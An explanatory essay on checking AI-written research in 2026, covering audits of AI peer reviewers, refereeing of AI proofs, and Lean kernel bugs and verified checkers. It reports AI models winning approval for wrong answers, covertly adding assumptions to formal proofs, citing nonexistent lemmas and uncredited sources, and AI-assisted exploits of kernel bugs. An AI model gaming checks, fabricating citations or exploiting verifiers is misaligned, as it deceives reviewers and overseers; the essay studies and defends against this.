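Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The best of twelve AI systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The three strongest found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3%, even though one was trained on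 about 79,000 human reviews.

Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and look up papers, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it only for a referee report. With detailed instructions it found 61%, because it began writing short programs to check the calculations. It still never opened the cited papers, and it caught only 27% of the false claims about them. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 47% of those claims. In machine learning, retrieving the papers made no clear difference, probably because the models' training data already covered the literature.

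These detection rates are about twice those of the medical referees, and Litvak's best system cost 30 cents a paper. But the comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different, none of the three groups reports how human referees did on the same altered papers, and comparing the best AI system with the average person is unfair. The tests used models available by the middle of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

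### False alarms

A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every error, so it also matters how many objections are wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their systems on the original papers, without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, and the automated judges rated only three of them clearly false. For most of the other systems, fewer than 10% of objections were false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

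Systems that make few false objections may still be unable to separate good papers from bad ones. Skepthical raised about seven objections to each unaltered paper, most of which may be fair, but someone still has to decide whether any of them undermines the result. If those decisions led journals to reject 20% of correct results, a 70% detection rate would leave 14% of accepted results wrong instead of 11%, and the field would lose 140 of its 700 correct results.

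Litvak did not measure false alarms. The system that found 71 planted errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the rest were right. Nguyen and colleagues put their system online, where users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike and complained most often about false or trivial objections. The number of comments still helped sort papers. When Nguyen and colleagues paired a highly regarded paper with a poorly regarded one, their best system made more comments on the poorly regarded one 83% of the time.

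In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist confirmed that an AI reviewer had spotted a physiologically impossible number, which appeared because the authors had listed their figures in the wrong order. Another thought an AI reviewer had misunderstood a paper that aimed to nearly match an existing method's accuracy with less computing. Only an expert can tell a real error from such a misunderstanding, so AI reviewers save less expert time than one would expect from their detection rates.

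### People who judge with AI help

AI can also help human reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 with nearly 45,000 reviews. About half were eligible for private AI feedback, which flagged vague criticisms and rude remarks and pointed out passages of the paper that reviewers had overlooked. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with the originals, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

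The acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial could not show whether AI helps reviewers find more errors, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the feedback to improve existing criticisms, not to suggest new ones. The trial showed that busy reviewers will act on AI advice about their reviews, at a cost of about 50 cents a review.

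In other experiments, people judged an AI's answers to questions that they couldn't reliably answer themselves. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge AI answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After the researchers trained the AI models to win human approval, the models were no more accurate, but people approved their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for the programming problems. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in work by an AI system that has learned to win their approval than they catch of honest mistakes.

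Akbir Khan and colleagues found a more hopeful result the same year. People answered questions about stories they could not read, while two AI models that had read them argued for opposite answers. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This supports the idea behind debate between AI systems, but the task was easier than judging research because each question had an answer in the story and the models could quote the passages that supported it.

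## AI-written research before human referees

Reviewers have been tested with planted errors, but in 2026 mathematicians also began to referee proofs written by AI systems, in which any mistakes were the systems' own. Some of these mistakes were of a kind that people rarely make, and experts needed a lot of time to find them.

### First Proof's first round

The First Proof project tests AI systems on real research problems. In February 2026 its team of eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their unreleased papers and gave everyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to prove six, although experts disagreed about one. Together, the two systems solved perhaps eight of the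 ten problems, at least in part. In the team's own tests, the best public models had solved two, and outside groups that linked several models together added only one more.

Daniel Litt said the AI systems also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He said that a model will overstate a published result it cites, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Referees can easily miss either error because they tend to trust citations and skim long calculations.

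Referees also judge authors by how they write. Someone who uses the vocabulary of a difficult subject correctly has usually spent years learning it and won't make elementary mistakes. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a member of the team, described his reaction to the AI proofs as "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" In the first round, people argued about the solutions in an online forum until they more or less agreed, with no formal grading.

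### Thirty referees in June

The second round was much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from unpublished work, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The team ran the AI systems itself, so nobody could help them, and gave each system 24 hours.

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public AI models many times while solving a problem. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used a Gemini model.

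Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to referee the results. The team labelled the solutions with animal names so that the referees would not know which system had written them. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions. (ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of server errors.) The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or rejected. Referees considered an error minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the repair.

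| System | Flawless or minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, five of them as essentially flawless, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus would probably have done better if software faults hadn't corrupted some of its runs. The harnesses cost far more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, and only ProofCouncil passed on more problems than it did.

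The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked seriously on their problem for a total of four or five months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no AI system made substantial progress on it. A referee therefore can't assume that an AI proof of an easy lemma is more likely to be correct than an AI proof of a hard one.

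Twenty-two of the 39 solutions, or 56%, did not contain an acceptable proof. If a journal received papers in that proportion and caught 30% of the bad ones, 47% of the papers it accepted would still be bad. If it caught 70%, the figure would be 28%. First Proof's referees probably did better than either rate, but they had unusual advantages. They were specialists in the exact subject, they sat together in one place, and their reports compare the AI solutions with the human one, a correct proof that an ordinary referee would not have.

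### Where the proofs went wrong

A problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov is the easiest to explain. Suppose several people own all the shares in a company, and each independently comes to a meeting with probability p. For which values of p will the people present own at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided?

If three people own a third each and p is 0.4, at least two of them must come. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so 0.4 is not one of the values. Similar examples rule out everything above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Every p up to 1/3 may work, but Milojević and Sudakov think proving this could be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost forty years. They proved it only for p up to 10^-46.

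ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a proof for the whole range up to 1/3, but it depended on two lemmas attributed to published papers that do not contain them. Even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would prove a form of another open conjecture. The Moonshot Harness used two similar lemmas, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only when p is 1/k for some whole number k, or 2/k with k at least 6. The second case appears to be new. The referees rejected the two more ambitious solutions and passed ProofCouncil's with minor revisions.

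False citations appeared repeatedly. For Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the paper doesn't contain it. In another problem, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the generality required. A referee can detect these inventions by reading the cited paper, but that takes time, and AI reviewers often skip it too, as Zubeldia and colleagues found with astrophysics papers.

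Some errors were subtler. One problem asked whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real theorem as though it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every starting state. The exceptions have probability zero, but handling them was the main difficulty of the problem, as was stated in the solution itself. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a new approach, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

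The AI systems generally wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes saying that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". Referees need the opposite. The systems did admit that several of their failed solutions were incomplete, which made those much easier to reject. ProofCouncil made real progress on Guth's problem and stated clearly that it had not reached the main result.

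The referees also objected to missing citations in correct solutions. Richard Schwartz had solved a problem about paper Möbius strips in a recent article, and he contributed a variant of it. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his argument. One of them followed the article line by line in places, down to the letters in its diagrams, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism. Missing citations also make a proof harder to check, because a referee who knows that a step comes from a published paper can look it up instead of working it out.

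Even the flawless proofs could be unpleasant to read. One referee found the technical arguments in the Moonshot Harness's solution to Greene and McCoy's problem so poorly motivated that the solution was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". None of the solutions to the Möbius problem included diagrams, which specialists in that subject depend on.

### The cost of refereeing

Thirty referees worked for two days, a total of 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half for each solution of at most twelve pages. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote nine of its solutions in under six hours, at an average of about $12 each. The experts' time was therefore by far the scarcer resource, and the team also needed several rounds of invitations to find them.

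Referees could not always reject wrong solutions quickly. One ProofCouncil solution relied on a claim about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independent vectors) that it presented as a known result. The claim was not in the literature, but the referees thought it was probably true. They took on much of the author's work by spending a lot of time looking for a proof, and they debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions. For another solution, a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the argument properly.

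### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published several hundred AI-written results at once. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results, almost all from a simple prompt to an AI model. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard counts 722 papers. The counts probably differ because one result can have more than one paper. For example, the release included two different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

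Refereeing all 722 papers would take about 1,100 expert-days if each took as long as one of First Proof's twelve-page solutions. That is more than seven weeks of full-time work for the thirty mathematicians who met at Harvard, and they wouldn't know enough about most of the subjects.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 that people can check only by reading them. By mid-November, three of these were retracted from OpenAI's release because of a sign error. That rate of less than 1% is weak evidence of how many papers are wrong, because it counts only the errors readers had found after five weeks, and nobody knows how many of the papers had been read closely.

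The Lean code is also weaker evidence than it appears. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved every main result. Buzzard thinks the company published while some of the formal proofs were still incomplete.

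Outsiders can at least run the code. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all the formal proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. But a mathematician still has to compare each formal theorem with its paper. As of mid-November, nobody had done that systematically for many of the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

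### How mathematicians reacted

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis got the warmest reception. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, while the weaker version is only that they stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on October 19 that human experts had unpacked a proof, and quoted a mathematician who called the implications "staggering". So within two weeks of the release, people had read the proof and begun to explain it. Few of the other papers are likely to attract such expert readers so quickly.

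Seven experts on formal proof gave a more mixed verdict. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) called the mathematics in the release astonishing and important, but accused OpenAI of "a remarkable disregard for readers". They found that most of the written proofs were impenetrable and that many differed from the accompanying Lean code in subtle or significant ways. A reader working through one of those proofs may be checking a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

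Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's work on the density of the Riemann zeta function's zeros, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians later built on them. They object to publishing hundreds of results without making them readable. For the 400 or so papers without Lean code, this objection also concerns verification, because nobody can check an argument they can't follow.

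In December, De Toffoli and Duede made a more radical criticism in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from, so much of what AI has produced does not count as proof. They also report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with the results. Their argument revives Tymoczko's objection to the four-colour proof, and Teller's reply still seems right. People can reasonably want more from mathematics than a list of true theorems, but a theorem isn't doubtful just because its machine-checked proof is unreadable.

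In a passage that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argues that the profession should give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for exposition, refereeing and finding the right proof. That might encourage more mathematicians to check proofs, because refereeing is now anonymous and does little for anyone's career. But training a specialist takes years, so the change would not quickly supply referees for a batch of papers like OpenAI's, which all arrived on one day.

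### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts, formed for this result, accepted the proof in November, within five weeks of its release.

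The twelve referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture worked for years before giving up. The Yang–Mills committee could presumably go faster because a computer had already checked the logical steps, so the experts only had to judge whether the theorem means what physicists and mathematicians want it to mean. The committee also had just one famous result to check, and it is much easier to recruit five experts for a Millennium Prize problem than for each of several hundred papers.

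The committee did complain, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. OpenAI had angered mathematicians in a similar way with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Avigad and colleagues mention concerns about how the company obtained that result and where the ideas came from. Including First Proof's Möbius solutions, there were at least three cases in 2026 where AI-written mathematics was correct but its sources were missing or in dispute.

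### When the human work was wrong

Checks also found errors in human work that year. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

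This will happen more often as AI systems improve. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and the answer key 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 8% of the problems, and the key will be wrong in three quarters of those cases, so a grader who always trusts the key would mark three correct answers wrong for every real mistake caught. Chandra and colleagues could settle their cases because someone could recheck a calculation and find where it went wrong.

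The same is true of an attack on a cryptographic system. HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was under consideration as a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

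The case also supports Wentworth's worry about security, because two years without a successful attack had looked like good evidence that HAWK was safe.

The most public case was a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for about twelve years without AI. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, his former supervisor at Stanford, had been closely reading the 940-page draft for months. Conrad and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year and announce the proof only after enough experts had checked it. On November 20 Levent Alpöge announced the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Vakil posted Masullo's draft the same day.

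About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models", according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). One key calculation might be wrong, and one inference did not hold. The draft had only placeholder text where it should have derived its conclusion, and the central theorem and its proof were missing. Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

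Treating this as a contest between AI readers and Conrad would be unfair. Masullo said that the draft was in no state to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors, so Conrad may well have known about some of them too. People can also notice a placeholder without an AI model. AI checkers raise false alarms, according to Nature, so an expert has to examine each reported problem before it counts against the proof.

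Still, eight hours is fast. Barry Mazur's six referees took about two months to find the gap in Wiles's 200 pages. In one evening, a few volunteers with AI help went through a manuscript almost five times as long and found places that deserved an expert's attention. Masullo had expected to spend about a year on corrections before anyone outside a small circle saw the draft. Conrad says it is now undergoing major revision.

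## AI-written proofs checked by machine

The referees of AI-written papers spent most of their time following arguments. When a proof comes with complete Lean code, a computer can check the argument. People still have to check that the theorem is the intended one and that they can rely on the software. In November 2026, volunteers made these checks for a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day.

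### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats each statement as a type, which specifies what counts as a proof of it. A proof is an object of that type, called a proof term. Take the statement that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. The proof term here is therefore the function that takes a pair (a, b) and returns (b, a). Lean's kernel confirms that b proves Q and a proves P, so the new pair has the right type. If the function returned (a, b) instead, the kernel would reject it, because the first item must prove Q and a proves P.

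Proof terms for research theorems are far too long to write by hand. People and AI systems write short commands, such as one to simplify an equation, and other parts of Lean turn these into a proof term. Because the kernel checks the finished term, those parts don't need to be free of bugs, just as the solver for the Pythagorean triples problem didn't.

Every proof also rests on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones: two statements that imply each other are equal, related objects can be treated as one object (as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction), and one can pick an element from any collection known to have one. Users can add further axioms, and Lean will accept whatever follows from them, so a careful reader uses Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. If the proof contains a "sorry", which stands in for a missing step, the list shows an extra axiom.

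Most mathematicians think of their subject as resting on set theory, but Lean uses type theory. Hales (2026) reassures them in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner. Werner shows how to translate set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets.

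Lean can also export finished proof terms to a file that contains none of the commands that produced them. A separately written checker can then check the file from the beginning. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug, which Lean (2026) gives as a reason for having several.

### Is it the right statement?

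Kevin Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the kernel sound?

On Xena, he illustrates the question about the statement with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and if a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but won't accept a proof of it.

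As with the list of simple groups, the more dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem easier to prove. Suppose a theorem about a natural number a was meant to exclude 0, but its author typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below 0, so the theorem would be true because it applied to nothing, and a short, useless proof would pass every later check.

A mathematician who knows Lean can quickly spot either slip in two lines of Lean. Spotting one is much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions. In November 2026, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, with no attempt at a proof. The classification of finite simple groups presents the same difficulty. Sometimes the problem is simpler. For some papers in OpenAI's October release, the Lean code does not state the main theorem.

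### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Buzzard ran into the practical difficulties when Anthropic asked him to look at a formal proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company announced on September 4, 2026. Dozens of Claude agents had written the proof between August 7 and 17. People occasionally suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

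The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In early attempts they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which others, so that an agent can see what needs proving next. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. On the fifth morning the agents planned to spend one to three weeks on the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

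The proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, over five times as many as Mathlib has. Anthropic says it took about six billion tokens (word fragments) of model output. Hales's earlier Flyspeck project took about 20 work-years to produce half a million lines.

Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because a Lean file can run programs and AI-written code might in theory delete his files. He soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The speed of the check therefore depends on access to expensive hardware.

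Compiling shows that the code proves something, but a person has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Reading the last line isn't enough, because the author may have changed what a symbol means somewhere in the 13 million lines. A program called comparator addresses this problem. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the reader supplies a short "challenge" file that states the theorem they want, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The author's code goes in a "solution" file. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly that theorem, using only the axioms the reader allows.

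The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-written proofs. This is sensible given how often agents have covertly added assumptions. Comparator matched Anthropic's theorem with Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nanoda also accepted the proof.

This settled very little for mathematicians. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and the code closely follows the early literature. He is more interested in how the speed will help with papers that people are less sure about. Some important results in his field rest on claims "known to the experts", and a formal proof would show exactly what those claims are.

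### Bugs in the kernel

Machine checking is worth little if the kernel accepts false proofs. A contradiction implies every statement, so a single bug that makes the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction can be used to "prove" anything. For years people found very few such bugs in Lean, but in the summer of 2026 they found several within weeks, mostly with AI help.

On July 22 the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so people who used comparator were safe.

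Three days later Ramana Kumar published a more troubling example, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new kinds of data in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such definitions into a simpler form before checking them. If a definition had a parameter that it never used, the translation dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression in that place. Nanoda did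 look there, but it had an unrelated bug, and the expression was one that this bug let through. Kiran Gopinathan traced the fault on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

The case shows that independent checkers protect less well against deliberate attacks than against honest mistakes. If two checkers each missed one honest mistake in a thousand, independently, only one in a million would get past both. But someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for an expression that exploits a bug in each. A second checker still makes this harder, because both bugs must exist at the same time. The nanoda bug had already been fixed when Kumar published, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected his proof.

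Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was more critical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel, and that storing whole proof terms for other programs to check is a burden that brings little benefit. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he suggests that the backup checker may fail too.

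Two days later de Moura described something close to a counterexample. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more bugs, and nanoda caught all of them. These deliberate tests show that nanoda would have stopped an attack through those bugs, though not that it has ever caught a false theorem in ordinary use. Paulson's complaint about size is harder to answer, since the Collatz bug was in the sort of complicated translation that he would keep out of a kernel. He adds that people have found such bugs in Isabelle too.

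Bugs in the software around the kernel can also make an invalid proof appear valid. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes one that the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in the routine that extracts part of a text string, not in the kernel's rules, and it occurred when a program requested a part at an extremely distant position. The company used it to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long.

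De Moura expects more of this. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote in a comment that Openwall (2026) quotes. They can do this when asked, but by December Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being told to. AI agents have taken other shortcuts in formal proofs without being asked, however, so it would be unwise to assume that they will exploit kernel bugs only when told to.

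### Checkers that come with a proof

One response was to have more checkers, though each could still have a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs them all on the same tests, had 36 by December, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). The site lists checkers written in Haskell, C# and TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for their papers.

A better response is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro began this work with *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker written in Lean itself so that Lean could be used to verify it. As of August 2026, the proof did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz bug, and the checker had the same bug, copied from the official kernel. De Moura thinks that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

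Breitner did not want to wait, so on July 30, while on leave, he described a different plan to Claude. The checker would justify every step in set theory, so that each accepted proof came with its own guarantee. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up. The attempt did produce a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from a few basic ones, which was useful for the next attempt.

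That attempt became con-leche. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof about it under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. Since 0 = 1 is not true of any sets, con-leche can't accept it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche does less work than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

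The proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but the running program also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting software that handles memory and large numbers. The string bug was in this layer. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. For a false proof to get past both programs, there would probably have to be a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's.

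The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and few mathematicians will worry about this one. A more awkward problem is that the official kernel checked the proof, although con-leche is meant to guard against mistakes in that kernel. This circularity would do harm only if the proof exploited a bug in the official kernel, concealing a bug in con-leche, and both checkers then accepted a false theorem. Buzzard's question about the statement also applies here, because people still have to read the theorem about con-leche and decide whether it guarantees what they want.

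Size may become a bigger problem than soundness. One formal proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to other checkers won't work at that size.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, five weeks after Lean began shipping with con-leche and con-ron. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining the argument. At 40 lines to a page and a minute a page, reading the code would take about three and a half years of full-time work.

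Nobody tried. Volunteers worked through Buzzard's four questions instead, and on November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The table compares the checks with those of Anthropic's proof in August.

| Question | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Right statement? | Already in Mathlib | Already in Mathlib |
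| Does it compile? | Yes, for Buzzard on a borrowed machine | Yes, for dozens of people |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator | Comparator and con-leche's own comparison tool |
| Is the proof valid? | Official kernel, nanoda | Official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others |

Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, vetted by experts in Lean and number theory, so nobody had to write one. Writing the statement could otherwise have been the slow part, as it is for the Hodge conjecture. Mathlib's version states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at negative even numbers. It also excludes the input 1, where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined but Mathlib assigns it a value because functions in Lean need one everywhere. Other theorems in Mathlib use the same definition of the zeta function, including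 the classical result that its value at 2 is π²/6, so someone would probably have noticed a mistake in it. The statement also predates the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib. The volunteers wrote a separate file that contained just the statement and imported only Mathlib, and both comparison tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement. Dozens of people compiled the library and got identical export files, so everyone was checking the same proof. The checkers then worked from the export file, so no program hidden in the source code could interfere with them.

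Alpöge had used Anthropic's models for the proof, and Claude also had a part in con-leche, so a sceptic might worry that the checker and the proof share a blind spot, or worse. This worry matters less because the official kernel and several third-party checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was willing to bet on the proof on the day of the announcement, before the certification. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened. He pointed out that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but none with one had.

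That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 55% of the papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code, so there was about a 17% chance that all three retracted papers would lack it by luck. The better argument is that a working kernel would reject a sign error, which led to the three retractions.

### A proof that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs reduce mistakes. They argue that proof is special because a mathematician who reads one has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anybody's word, and can in principle check the proof alone. They object to AI-written proofs because this works only if a person can grasp the ideas, and a person can't grasp them from 17 million lines of code.

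One reply is that a formal proof also lets people avoid taking someone's word. Anyone with a large enough computer can download Alpöge's code and run a checker, or write a new one if they distrust the existing ones. They still have to trust hardware and a good deal of software, but in practice this takes less trust than accepting many famous theorems. Most mathematicians who cite the classification of finite simple groups, for example, trust a hundred colleagues, some of whom turned out to have made mistakes.

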